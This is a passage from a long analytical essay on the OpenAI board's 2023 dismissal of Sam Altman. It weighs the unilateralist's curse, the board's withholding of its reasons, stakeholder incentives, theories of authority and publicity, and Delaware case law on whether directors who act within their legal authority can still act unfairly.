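Bostrom and colleagues also give an argument for excluding people. In their example, five nations plan to vote on a climate project, but one of them intends to go ahead whatever the result. It may be unfair to let that nation influence the others when it will not accept the same limits. By this reasoning, employees who would have left with Altman even after losing a vote had a weaker claim to take part in one, though the directors would also have had to accept the result if they lost.

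Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote, but note that the people able to act are usually easy to identify. For the dismissal, that suggests the board. This is the most convincing answer if the vote is meant to correct for the curse, because the curse arises only among people who could act. Other people's opinions could still have been useful evidence, since each group knew some things better than the others did.

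### What the others knew and what they stood to lose

The employees had the most obvious conflict of interest, because dismissing Altman put at risk the planned share sale they were waiting for. Heath describes a message Lightcap sent while Microsoft was discussing hiring Altman and most of the staff. In it, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure averages more than $30 million for each of about 770 employees, though some held far more than others.

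Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). By the time of that offer, employees had less to lose by leaving. On 16 November, before the offer, their savings depended much more on whether the sale went ahead.

A financial interest shared by so many people can make a large vote less reliable than chance. Suppose that a dismissal has a true value of +1 and that employees' individual errors in estimating it are independent. If the financial interest lowered every employee's estimate by 1.1, each would support the dismissal with a probability of 46 per cent, and a majority of 770 voters would approve it only about 1 per cent of the time. Without that interest, a majority would almost certainly approve it.

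Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman against his own financial interest. His vested shares were worth about $4 billion, so he put more of his own money at risk than almost anyone. His later change of mind did suit his finances, but he testified that he had not been worried about his equity and had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

The employees' financial interest was a reason to discount their opinion of Altman, but it was also a good guide to what they would do. Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly about the dismissal. The planned share sale alone should have made him doubt this. The press had reported on the sale in October, so the directors could have taken it into account without consulting anyone or risking a leak. Waiting until it closed would have removed one reason for the staff to resist, though it would also have given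 Altman more time to act against the board.

Microsoft's interest was financial too, and it probably knew little about what Altman had told the board. But it knew better than anyone whether it would keep supporting OpenAI without him. Altman and Brockman had the strongest personal interest in the outcome, but they could also have told the directors things about the disputed conversations that nobody else could. People with a stake in a decision can still provide essential information, as long as the listener allows for that stake.

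Murati knew more than most about both Altman's conduct and the company's ability to survive without him. She testified that after the firing OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report.

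Nobody can test this claim, because Altman did return. Murati also has an interest in presenting her part as necessary. She helped create the danger she described by trying to rehire Altman and by being the first to sign the employees' letter. Field reports that Toner testified that Murati had held back to find out which way the wind was blowing, without realising that "she was the wind".

If Toner is right about Murati's influence, the directors had even more reason to ask her, before they signed, whether she would defend the dismissal to her staff. A refusal would have been a strong sign that the dismissal would fail.

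## Withholding the reasons after the decision

Murati would have needed reasons she could repeat to defend the dismissal to her staff, and the board published almost none. OpenAI gave only one reason in its announcement of 17 November, that Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board. Much of the rest was praise for Murati, in whom the directors had "the utmost confidence" and from whom they expected a "seamless transition".

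### What people asked for and what they got

The next day, news outlets reported on a memo to employees from Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. According to Fortune (2023), he ruled out "malfeasance" and any problem with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. To most employees this probably sounded like a personal quarrel. Toner later complained that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Her complaint is just about compatible with Lightcap's wording, because it concerned what Altman told the board and not the processes themselves, but nobody could have guessed it from the memo.

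The four directors wrote to staff themselves on Sunday night. In their memo, quoted in the New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), they called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They again cited no incident. Investors other than Microsoft had found out from social media and heard nothing more all weekend. According to Gizmodo, even Nadella could not get an answer about why the board had acted.

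OpenAI's executives had asked repeatedly for specifics. Employees told the directors in an open letter of 20 November that despite these requests "you have never provided any written evidence" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). The outside directors had Sutskever's memo at the time.

The directors did explain themselves to a few people in private. Early on Monday, Murati texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", according to Field. Shear (2023) wrote in the post announcing his appointment that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, but he told the public only that it did not involve a specific disagreement about safety. People replying to him immediately asked what the reasoning was.

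Shear also wrote that the process and communications around the removal had been "handled very badly". He planned to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to produce a full report on the whole affair. He held the job for about 72 hours (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*) and said he was "deeply pleased" with the outcome. A new board took over the investigation.

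### Murati and the missing endorsement

Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati had failed to understand, "either willfully or not", that she herself had a pivotal part in legitimising it. She called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

Both are easy to sympathise with. Murati faced several hundred upset employees and wanted something from the board that would satisfy them. But she was one of the few people who could have supplied it, since she had seen much of the conduct in question and the staff trusted her. Each looked to the other for an explanation, and the staff did not get one.

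Murati soon began to act against the board. She told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the directors' Sunday memo. She told Altman she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Her texts also indicate that she had rehired Altman, and that D'Angelo knew. By Monday morning she was telling Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign.

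Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter, which criticised the directors for replacing her "against the best interests of the company". Most of the people who signed after her probably did not know how much of the evidence against Altman had come from her.

In 2024 Murati denied through a lawyer that she had gone to the board to get Altman fired, and said she had given the directors only feedback Altman had already heard from her. This fits her later testimony that her concerns were about management. Toner claimed that the executives who complained had told the board Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. She did not name them, but if Murati was one of them, Murati's account is harder to reconcile with Toner's.

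At the 2026 trial, the court heard a recording in which lawyers asked Murati whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023. Dupré reports that she answered "Not always," which is very close to the board's own phrase. If she had said this to employees on 17 November, they would have heard it from someone they knew instead of getting an unexplained accusation from directors many of them had never met. That might still not have saved the dismissal, because she could have added, as she did under oath, that she wanted Altman to stay.

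### How the reasons came out

Toner spoke first, telling The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, after leaving the board, that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and was meant to strengthen OpenAI. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner still declined to describe what had happened. By then, newspapers and magazines were publishing parts of the story from unnamed sources.

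The new board explained little more than the old one. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the outside law firm's review, which traced the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the prior board. This restated the original ground in slightly different words. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Toner and McCauley criticised this in The Economist, although they had told the staff even less in November.

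Toner gave the first detailed examples in May 2024, six months after the dismissal, when she described the launch of ChatGPT, the OpenAI Startup Fund and the attempt to remove her from the board. Hetzner quotes her as saying that this was her first long interview since the investigation closed, which suggests she had been waiting for it to finish. She also said that the executives who had complained about Altman had since tried to minimise what they told the board.

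In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an account by its reporter Keach Hagey, taken from her book about OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, thought it settled most of the important remaining questions. A summary of the account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he had to go.

In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that, besides the memo about Altman, he had written a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. The directors had given no hint of this in their 2023 public announcement, which presented Brockman's loss of the chair simply as part of the "transition".

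The trial in 2026 added testimony from Toner, McCauley and Murati, along with private messages. Murati said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. During the crisis she texted Altman, "Sam this is very bad", Fortune reported. McCauley told the court that the board's mandate was to oversee the for-profit company and that its main way of doing so "was being called into question", as quoted in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

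McCauley's explanation is almost the same as the one in the directors' Sunday memo two and a half years earlier. The general ground for the dismissal never changed, and Sutskever wrote his memo before the vote, so the directors did not invent their case afterwards. Whether the case was strong enough is a separate question, but on 17 November most of what they eventually disclosed was already available to them.

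### Can later silence make the curse worse?

In the strict model, withholding the reasons after the decision cannot change the chance of a mistaken action. That chance depends on how many agents can act, how large their errors are and what threshold they use. The four directors had already signed by the time OpenAI published its announcement, so no explanation could make their judgment better or worse.

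What the directors expected to publish could have affected their decision, because people form that expectation before they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes the legal philosopher David Luban, who argues that the best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies will have to withstand it. The same should be true of a board. A director who knows that Kwon will read the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo has a strong reason to ask Kwon about it first.

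Expecting to publish could affect a decision in two ways, and they are not equally welcome. The directors might check their evidence more carefully, which makes their errors smaller. Or they might become more timid and act only when the case looks overwhelming. For one person deciding, with a true value of −1 for a mistaken dismissal and +1 for a justified one, the model gives:

| Effect of expecting to publish | Mistaken dismissal goes ahead | Justified dismissal goes ahead |
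|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 84% |
| Typical error shrinks by a quarter | 9% | 91% |
| Decider acts only on an estimate above 0.5 | 7% | 69% |

Better checking improves the results in both columns. Timidity prevents slightly more mistakes than better checking does in this example, but it also stops many justified dismissals, and a board that oversees a powerful chief executive may already be too reluctant to act.

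The four directors do not seem to have prepared a case for publication. They had nothing in writing ready for the staff, and Sutskever had not established whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the deployment safety board, which anyone drafting a public statement about it would have needed to know. They may still have expected to explain themselves later and been prevented by events. Either way, the harm would have come from weak checking before the vote, and the silence afterwards is only a sign of that weak checking.

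A second argument concerns the people affected by the decision. Bostrom and colleagues warn that reversible actions may lead to a "costly tug-o-war between disagreeing agents". Something very similar happened at OpenAI. The board dismissed Altman, Murati rehired him, the board replaced Murati, Microsoft offered Altman a laboratory, and the staff threatened to follow him there.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes sharing data and reasoning as its first remedy. Only OpenAI's board could dismiss the CEO, but Microsoft, the executives and the staff could each make a dismissal fail. This resembles what the paper calls a spoiler case, in which any one party can block an action that would benefit everyone. If a dismissal has a true value of +1, and each of the three judges that value independently with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation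 is 1, the chance that at least one will wrongly resist is about 40 per cent. If seeing the evidence halved the standard deviation, the chance would fall to about 7 per cent. On these assumptions, withholding the reasons makes a good dismissal much less likely to survive.

Without the board's evidence, people guessed at its reasons. Robison reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of AI seriously. Musk circulated a letter supposedly written by former OpenAI employees, but Gizmodo found no evidence that it was genuine. Even Murati, who had heard the reasons, told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". Her account is hard to reconcile with Toner's and Shear's denials that safety was the issue.

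But better information would not have persuaded everyone. In the previous section's example, each employee had a 46 per cent chance of supporting a good dismissal because of their financial interest. Halving the remaining error would lower this to 42 per cent, because people would follow their bias more reliably. Murati heard the case for dismissing Altman and still worked to bring him back. The next board had the law firm's findings and kept him on. He was still chief executive after the trial made the evidence public.

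These later judgments are a poor test of what an explanation would have achieved on the first day, because by March 2024 Altman had been back for months and removing him again would have risked a second crisis. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the directors gave up a chance to persuade some executives, and perhaps Nadella, when a few people could have changed the outcome.

### The case for saying little

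The best reason for silence was to protect the people who had talked to the board. Toner has said that employees feared retaliation, and an account of Altman's conduct towards his executives would have made one or two of them easy to identify. OpenAI also had exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Although the provision doesn't show that he would have punished a witness, it shows how much an employee might have stood to lose by speaking out.

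But this reason applies to only some of the evidence. The outside directors could have described how they learned of ChatGPT's launch and of Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund without exposing anyone, because neither discovery came from an informant. McCauley could also have said that Altman had misreported her view of Toner, though that would have revealed a conversation with another director. These examples might have seemed thin on their own, as critics said in 2024.

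Legal risk is another plausible reason. A public accusation of lying invites a defamation suit, and anything the directors wrote that weekend could have turned up later in an investor's lawsuit. Altman wondered in his texts whether they were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits". Witnesses in American courts are generally safe from defamation claims over their testimony, which may be partly why the directors were much more forthcoming at the trial. But the risk was small for plain statements of fact, such as how the board had learned about ChatGPT.

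The directors reportedly cited legal reasons at the time. It is less clear whether their own lawyers told them to say nothing. They had consulted lawyers before the vote, but the pressure Toner has described publicly came from a lawyer for OpenAI. By her account, this lawyer warned her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal duties a director owes to the organisation, unless she resigned at once. She called this an "intimidation tactic". The warning was about whether she should resign, so it cannot explain why the board had given no examples on Friday. If the directors' own lawyers did advise silence, the directors were in a difficult position, because silence was legally safest but also likely to lose them the staff.

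They may also have had a tactical reason. From Saturday they were discussing Altman's possible return, and publishing a list of his alleged deceptions would have made any settlement harder. This should have mattered less by Sunday night, when they had decided against his return and were asking the staff to accept Shear.

### Withholding a reason and hiding that there is one

A board can keep its evidence confidential and still be open about doing so. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that, roughly, government officials may keep a policy or process secret if the decision to keep it secret is public. Citizens can then argue about whether the secrecy is reasonable without seeing what it covers. If officials also hide that a secret exists, nobody outside knows there is anything to question.

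Thompson was writing about democracies, and OpenAI's employees did not elect its board. The board still had reason to meet a similar standard, because it had promised to act for humanity and needed the cooperation of people who could leave.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick took the opposite view from Thompson's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that some acts might be right only if they stayed secret, and that people should keep this doctrine fairly secret too. Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. Kant's test leaves room for ordinary secrets. A government can keep the date of a raid on the mafia secret and still say openly that it carries out surprise raids. Similarly, a board could openly adopt the rule that it will protect confidential witnesses when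 it dismisses an executive.

By Thompson's standard, the board handled its main reason fairly well. Everyone knew from the first announcement that it had lost trust in Altman and that there must be specific reasons why. But the board failed to say publicly that it was withholding those specifics, or why. Employees could not tell whether it was protecting someone or following legal advice, or whether it had no good evidence. By Monday, many had concluded that it had no good evidence.

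The board did worse with Brockman and Murati. It announced Brockman's departure from the chair without mentioning that a critical memo about him existed. The memo may have had little to do with the decision, but readers had no reason to ask. The directors also praised Murati, the new interim chief executive, without disclosing that she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman.

Hiding Murati's part is easier to defend. If the directors had admitted that a senior executive had given them screenshots, employees could have narrowed the source to very few people. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because confirming it would reveal its contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even this can satisfy Kant's test, provided that the permissible grounds for refusing are open to public debate and there are procedural checks.

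A short statement could have met Thompson's condition without naming her. The directors could have described the incidents they had witnessed themselves, said they were withholding some evidence to protect people who had spoken in confidence, and appointed an outside investigator to examine the rest of the evidence. Shear promised an investigator on the third day, when hundreds of employees were already preparing to leave. Announcing one on the first day would have given the staff a reason to wait for the findings. It would also have committed the directors to accepting an outsider's view of their evidence, including the parts they had not checked.

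## Whether acting within authority settles the question

Defenders of the OpenAI board can answer complaints about secrecy and missing reasons by pointing out that the decision belonged to the board. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman.
2. The people who worked for OpenAI or invested in it had accepted that arrangement.
3. A body entitled to decide need not defer to those who disagree.
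4. So the charge that the board acted unilaterally fails.

Each of the first three steps is at least partly true. But the conclusion follows only if a body with the power to decide may decide however it likes. Delaware's courts reject that idea, and the best-known philosophical defences of authority don't support it.

### What the outside lawyers concluded

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review Altman's dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the prior board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it.

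But WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had believed that the dismissal would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. The review also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The board had discretion because Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. It could lawfully have kept him or dismissed him. WilmerHale's finding leaves open which was the better choice, so it is not a verdict that the directors were wrong to dismiss him.

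The lawyers' client, the new board, had a stake in their findings. Taylor and Summers had joined it under the same deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to go would have obliged them to undo that deal. Altman's opponents still had some voice on the board, because D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, was also a member. OpenAI published only this short summary, so outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers weighed Murati's screenshots against Altman's explanations, or what kind of conduct they thought would have mandated removal.

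Some of the review's findings require less trust in the review than others. Toner's own testimony confirms that the directors consulted very few people. The conclusion that the dismissal was within their power is more believable because it did not help Altman, whose new board had commissioned the review. It is still a law firm's opinion and not a court's ruling.

### Legally possible and still unfair

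OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware judges test directors' actions in two ways. *An Entirely Fair Transaction Might Still Be Inequitable or Unjustified* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, quotes the test from *Bäcker v. Palisades*, decided the same year, in which a court looks "first for legal authorization, and second [for] equity". Equity here roughly means fairness in light of the duties directors owe. A judge can therefore undo a board's action even if the board had the power to take it and followed every written rule.

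The principle goes back to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.* (1971). A group of stockholders planned to campaign for a new board at the company's annual meeting on 11 January 1972. The managers brought the meeting forward to 8 December 1971, which left the stockholders little time to campaign, and pointed out that a new state law allowed the change. The court restored the original date. It held that managers who used the law to keep themselves in office were acting for an unfair purpose, and that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible".

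The dismissal seems to fit this pattern poorly. Altman had tried to get Toner off the board a month earlier, and dismissing him ended that threat, so his supporters could argue that the directors were protecting their seats. But Foley & Lardner's article for LegalTech News, which raises the possibility of entrenchment, finds no sign in the available reports that any director stood to gain personally. The day after the dismissal, the directors also agreed in principle to resign, which people clinging to office seldom do. And the managers in *Schnell* were obstructing stockholders who had a right to replace them, whereas OpenAI had no such outside voters.

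*VGS v. Castiel* (2000) looks more like the OpenAI case, because two people signed papers without telling a colleague. According to Quimbee's case summary, David Castiel controlled 75 per cent of a satellite business run by three managers. He could appoint and remove two of them, and chose himself and Tom Quinn. The third, Peter Sahagen, owned the other 25 per cent and persuaded Quinn that Castiel could not run the business properly.

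The company's agreement let two managers act in writing without telling the third. Sahagen and Quinn used this rule to merge the business into a new corporation, roughly reversing the stakes of Sahagen and Castiel. Delaware's Court of Chancery held the merger invalid because the two managers had breached their duty of loyalty to Castiel, who could have removed Quinn if he had known about the plan. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in a short order, *VGS, Inc. v. Castiel et al. and Virtual Geosatellite, LLC* (2001), and cited *Schnell*.

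Two years after the first ruling, the Court of Chancery decided *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), a case with facts similar to OpenAI's. Joseph Adlerstein was the founder, chairman and chief executive of SpectruMedix, a maker of scientific instruments, and controlled a majority of the votes. According to Caddell's summary of the case, the company was running short of money when two directors learned from a consultant's report that he had not been fully candid. At a special meeting, the board approved an investment that gave an outsider new shares and took away Adlerstein's voting control. It then removed him as chief executive. Nobody had told him beforehand that the investment was on the agenda. The court ordered the decision undone because, with fair warning, he could have used his votes to replace the other directors.

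Castiel and Adlerstein each had the power to change the board by himself, and secrecy kept them from using it before the board acted. Altman, by contrast, had one vote in six and an ally with another, so he could not have removed anybody without persuading two more directors. He also owned no OpenAI shares, so the directors took no property from him. Both rulings protect an owner from colleagues who take away his control, so they apply only weakly to a chief executive who owns no shares.

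### The founder of Allegro

Eldon Klaassen's case is a closer match, and he lost it. He had run Allegro, the Dallas software company he founded, since 1984. Revenue fell far short of the forecasts he had given investors, senior executives resigned because they found him hard to work with, and he dismissed his head of sales four days before the end of the company's best sales quarter. By October 2012 the other four directors had decided to replace him.

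The directors did not tell Klaassen that they would vote on it. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which tried the case in 2013, quoted one director's explanation that the last thing they wanted was "an irate CEO with access to code, with access to cash", and above all with access to the employees. One of them emailed Klaassen a false reason for the company's lawyer attending the regular board meeting on 1 November. At that meeting, the directors asked Klaassen to leave the room, confirmed their decision, called him back in and voted.

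On appeal, in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors have no right to know a regular meeting's agenda in advance. It said it did not approve of deception, but it did not decide whether the false email made the dismissal unfair, because Klaassen had behaved as if he accepted the result. He had helped his successor take over, negotiated for a consulting job and waited seven months before suing. The court also limited *VGS* to its own facts.

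*Klaassen* supports the OpenAI directors' position. Like the directors in that case, they feared what the chief executive would do if warned, and neither Delaware court treated that fear as improper. The Court of Chancery also doubted that a chief executive who sits on the board should have a special right to advance notice so that he can change the board before it acts. It wrote that such a right would make him a "super director".

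OpenAI's directors compare less favorably with Allegro's on preparation. Allegro's directors first discussed replacing Klaassen on 7 August, almost three months before they voted. In September two of them met him separately and warned him that his job was in danger. One director interviewed a departing executive about his reasons for leaving. The board recruited a successor from among its members, an experienced chief executive, and had lawyers draft the resolution. Minutes before telling Klaassen, the directors told the finance chief and the company's lawyer to secure the bank accounts and other key assets. They delayed any announcement and invited Klaassen to write his own account of the change.

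Klaassen still caused trouble, but the company did not collapse. He emailed ExxonMobil, a major customer, to say that Allegro had become dysfunctional, and he criticised the new management to employees over lunches and drinks.

Allegro's directors kept the vote secret but did not hide the problem from Klaassen, who knew in September that he might lose his job and had several weeks to change his behaviour or argue his case. Altman had answered questions about some of the OpenAI board's complaints, but there is no public account of anyone telling him that his job depended on the answers. Such a warning would have been riskier at OpenAI, where the plan would have failed if a single director had changed sides, whereas Klaassen's opponents needed only three of their four votes.

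### Fair notice to directors who could not win

A more recent decision would have given Altman a better argument. In *Ghatty v. Mudili* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on a dispute at Altumind, a small business-services company with five directors. Three of them, led by the company's president, arranged a special meeting. The notice said the meeting would cover financial records and a proposed "role expansion" for a fourth director, Alireza Naderi, who was head of sales. Naderi and the fifth director did not attend, and the three voted to remove both of them as officers.

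The notice satisfied the bylaws, which did not require the president to state the purpose of a board meeting, and a majority of directors could remove an officer at any time. The judge nevertheless ruled that both men were still officers, calling the notice a "bait-and-switch" because it had hidden the purpose of the meeting.

The three directors argued that proper notice would have changed nothing, since they had the votes and the other two could not have stopped them. That inability to stop the decision is almost exactly what separates Altman from Castiel and Adlerstein. The judge rejected the argument because fair notice would have let the two men prepare a response, take legal advice and try to persuade their colleagues. She also cited an earlier decision on the value of deliberation by the whole board. Her reasoning implies that a director has a claim to be heard even when he is certain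 to lose the vote.

There are several reasons not to apply *Ghatty* directly to OpenAI. It is a trial court's decision, issued two years after the dismissal. Altumind's directors sent a misleading notice, whereas OpenAI's sent none. The case also concerned a special board meeting, while OpenAI's directors could remove a fellow director by written consent, without a meeting. Nobody has tested whether a court would require fair warning before a removal by written consent.

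*Bäcker v. Palisades*, the source of the two-part test, raises a similar problem. The law firm Morris James explains that two directors drew a third to a meeting under false pretences and used their majority to replace the chief executive, and that the successful argument against them was that they had acted unfairly. Altman did not know why Sutskever wanted him on a video call on 17 November. But by Field's account the four had signed the dismissal the day before, so they did not need him on the call except to tell him about it.

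### Why the paperwork matters

The order in which the four directors signed their documents could have decided a lawsuit. In *Klaassen*, the Court of Chancery tried to reconcile a century of decisions about notice. It suggested that when directors break a notice rule in the bylaws, whatever they decide at the meeting is void and has no legal effect. When they follow the bylaws but treat a colleague unfairly, the decision is only voidable, which means it stands unless somebody challenges it successfully, and anyone who has accepted it loses the right to object. The Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected this general rule.

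If the other four directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board before dismissing Altman as chief executive, they followed the bylaws, and Altman could have complained only that they had treated him unfairly. If they dismissed him while he and Brockman were still directors, they probably broke the bylaws, and the dismissal might have been void from the start.

Altman never sued, and the question lost its practical importance when he returned, without his board seat. On the committee's recommendation, the new board endorsed the decision to "rehire" him, which implies that the dismissal had taken effect. A court might well have treated his agreement to those terms much as the court in Klaassen's case treated Klaassen's help with the handover.

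Delaware law also lets a company's stockholders cure the defect in a voidable act by approving it. In an ordinary company, that means persuading people outside the boardroom, but OpenAI's only members were its directors. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, the four remaining directors could in principle have approved their own conduct, though a judge asked to enforce fairness might not have accepted that approval.

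Much of this also applies to charities. Delaware's corporation statute covers nonprofits in largely the same way as companies, according to Foley & Lardner, and in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) the state's Supreme Court held that nonprofit directors' duties are measured by standards from for-profit cases. *Nevins v. Bryan* (2005), which the Court of Chancery discussed in *Klaassen*, concerned an executive director who also sat on the board. After police arrested him, his colleagues held several meetings without giving him notice. They later confirmed their decisions and removed him at a meeting he attended. He sued a year afterwards and lost, because the earlier defects were curable and he had waited too long.

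Nonprofit directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves reasonably before they decide. Foley & Lardner thought the speed of the dismissal, Brockman's exclusion and the board's lack of preparation for the reaction cast doubt on whether the directors had done so, but it accepted that the answer depended on facts that no outsider knew in early 2024. The directors' later testimony has made some of those facts public. They had discussed Altman for weeks and taken legal advice, which Delaware courts count in a board's favour, but they had not checked some allegations that two conversations might have settled.

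A court would probably not have overturned the dismissal merely because it thought the directors had chosen badly. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, judges generally leave a decision alone if the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts. The rule protects bad decisions as well as good ones, because judges do not want to run companies. A director can therefore win in court without showing that the decision was right.

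### What investors and employees had agreed to

OpenAI had warned its investors and employees that the board might act against their financial interests. When it created the for-profit company in 2019, it said that every investor and employee signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Altman told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important.

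Given these agreements, an investor who had read the terms could not fairly object to the board putting the mission before the share sale. Foley & Lardner doubted that the law lets directors put the interests of "all of humanity" entirely ahead of those of investors and employees. That doubt seems too strong for a charity whose investors had accepted those terms in writing. But a board that destroyed the company for no clear benefit to anyone would be hard to defend even under those terms.

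People can accept a decision-maker without accepting each decision or every way of reaching one. Those who agree to arbitration accept that they may lose, but not that the arbitrator may rule without reading the file. OpenAI's employees could consistently accept the board's authority to decide whether Altman stayed as CEO and still expect it to ask Kwon what he had said about GPT-4 Turbo.

Employees had not promised to stay and had a legal right to resign. Microsoft had a right to offer them jobs, and investors could decline to put in more money. If having the right to do something settles whether one should do it, then nobody can criticise the revolt that brought Altman back. Anyone who thinks the staff were wrong to undermine the board must appeal to something besides legal rights, such as loyalty to the mission or the danger of letting a popular executive escape supervision. Those are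 good grounds for criticism, but critics of the board may then also ask whether the directors used their own rights well.

The largest group the board served was humanity, which OpenAI had promised to benefit but which had no vote and had signed no agreement. In an ordinary company, stockholders can replace a board that performs badly, a right the court protected in *Schnell*. OpenAI's directors answered only to each other and, at a distance, to the attorneys general who supervise charities. Because so few people could hold them to account, they had more reason than most boards to be careful before acting.

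### A right to make mistakes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that it is quite normal to have a right to do something wrong. A right that covered only correct choices would leave its holder very little to choose. One of his examples is a lottery winner who spends all the money on racehorses and champagne and refuses to give any to a deserving charity. The winner acts badly, and other people may tell him so, but they may not stop him. In Waldron's account, a right of this kind gives others a duty not to interfere, but it doesn't give its holder a reason to use it in a particular way or make the choice a good one.

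If the board had a right like this, in one sense it did not need to defer to its critics, because they were not entitled to prevent the dismissal. But pointing to that right would not answer someone who accepted that the directors had it and thought they had misused it.

Waldron's argument also fits a board poorly. He defends rights to do wrong because it matters that people make certain important choices about their own lives for themselves, even when they choose badly. The directors of a charity have no comparable interest in being free to run it badly. They hold their power on behalf of other people, so others need a different reason to tolerate their mistakes.

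Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is normally justified by the service it provides. On his account, one person has authority over another if the second is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's instructions than by working things out for himself. An arbitrator's ruling, for example, replaces the arguments that each side brought. If the parties obeyed it only when they thought it correct, there would have been no point in going to an arbitrator. A legitimate authority can therefore bind people even when it is mistaken.

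Applied to OpenAI, Raz's test is whether employees who cared about the mission would have served it better by accepting the board's judgment of Altman than by relying on their own. The standard model from the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of the answer. Suppose that a dismissal has a true value of either +1 or −1, that all four directors must agree to it, and that they share half of their error variance. The chance that a dismissal they agree on is justified then depends on how common justified dismissals are among those that boards consider, and on whether the directors are biased:

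| Dismissals under consideration that would be justified | Directors unbiased | Directors overrate the case for dismissal by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 97% | 82% |
| One in ten | 77% | 34% |

An employee who believed the directors were impartial had good reason to trust them even if he would have voted the other way, but one who suspected they had heard only one side, and who thought a successful founder seldom deserves to be fired, had good reason not to. Because the staff knew little about the outside directors on 17 November and had seen none of the evidence, many of them could not tell whether they had good reason to trust the directors.

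Raz also thought that authority can vary by subject, so a government may have less authority over an expert on matters within his expertise. The OpenAI directors knew better than almost anyone how Altman had dealt with the board, but Murati and Nadella knew more about whether the company would survive without him. By Raz's test, the staff had more reason to accept the board's view that Altman was untrustworthy than its assumption that his departure would be manageable.

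Raz's account may have a further limit, because he left open whether authorities bind people when their mistakes are clear. Some mistakes are clear even to people who have not followed the reasoning. In a long sum of whole numbers and one fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number answer is wrong, however small the error, while an error of thousands might take an hour to find. The employees could not judge Altman's candour without the evidence, but by Monday they could see for themselves that the handover was failing.

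Raz's argument is about how people under an authority should treat its decisions, and it doesn't establish that those decisions are good. He held that authorities should decide on the basis of the reasons that already apply to the people they govern, which at OpenAI meant asking whether the mission would be better served without Altman. The board's decision can be a sufficient reason for an employee to report to Murati, but a director who is still deciding how to vote cannot rely on it.

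### A check that needs no permission

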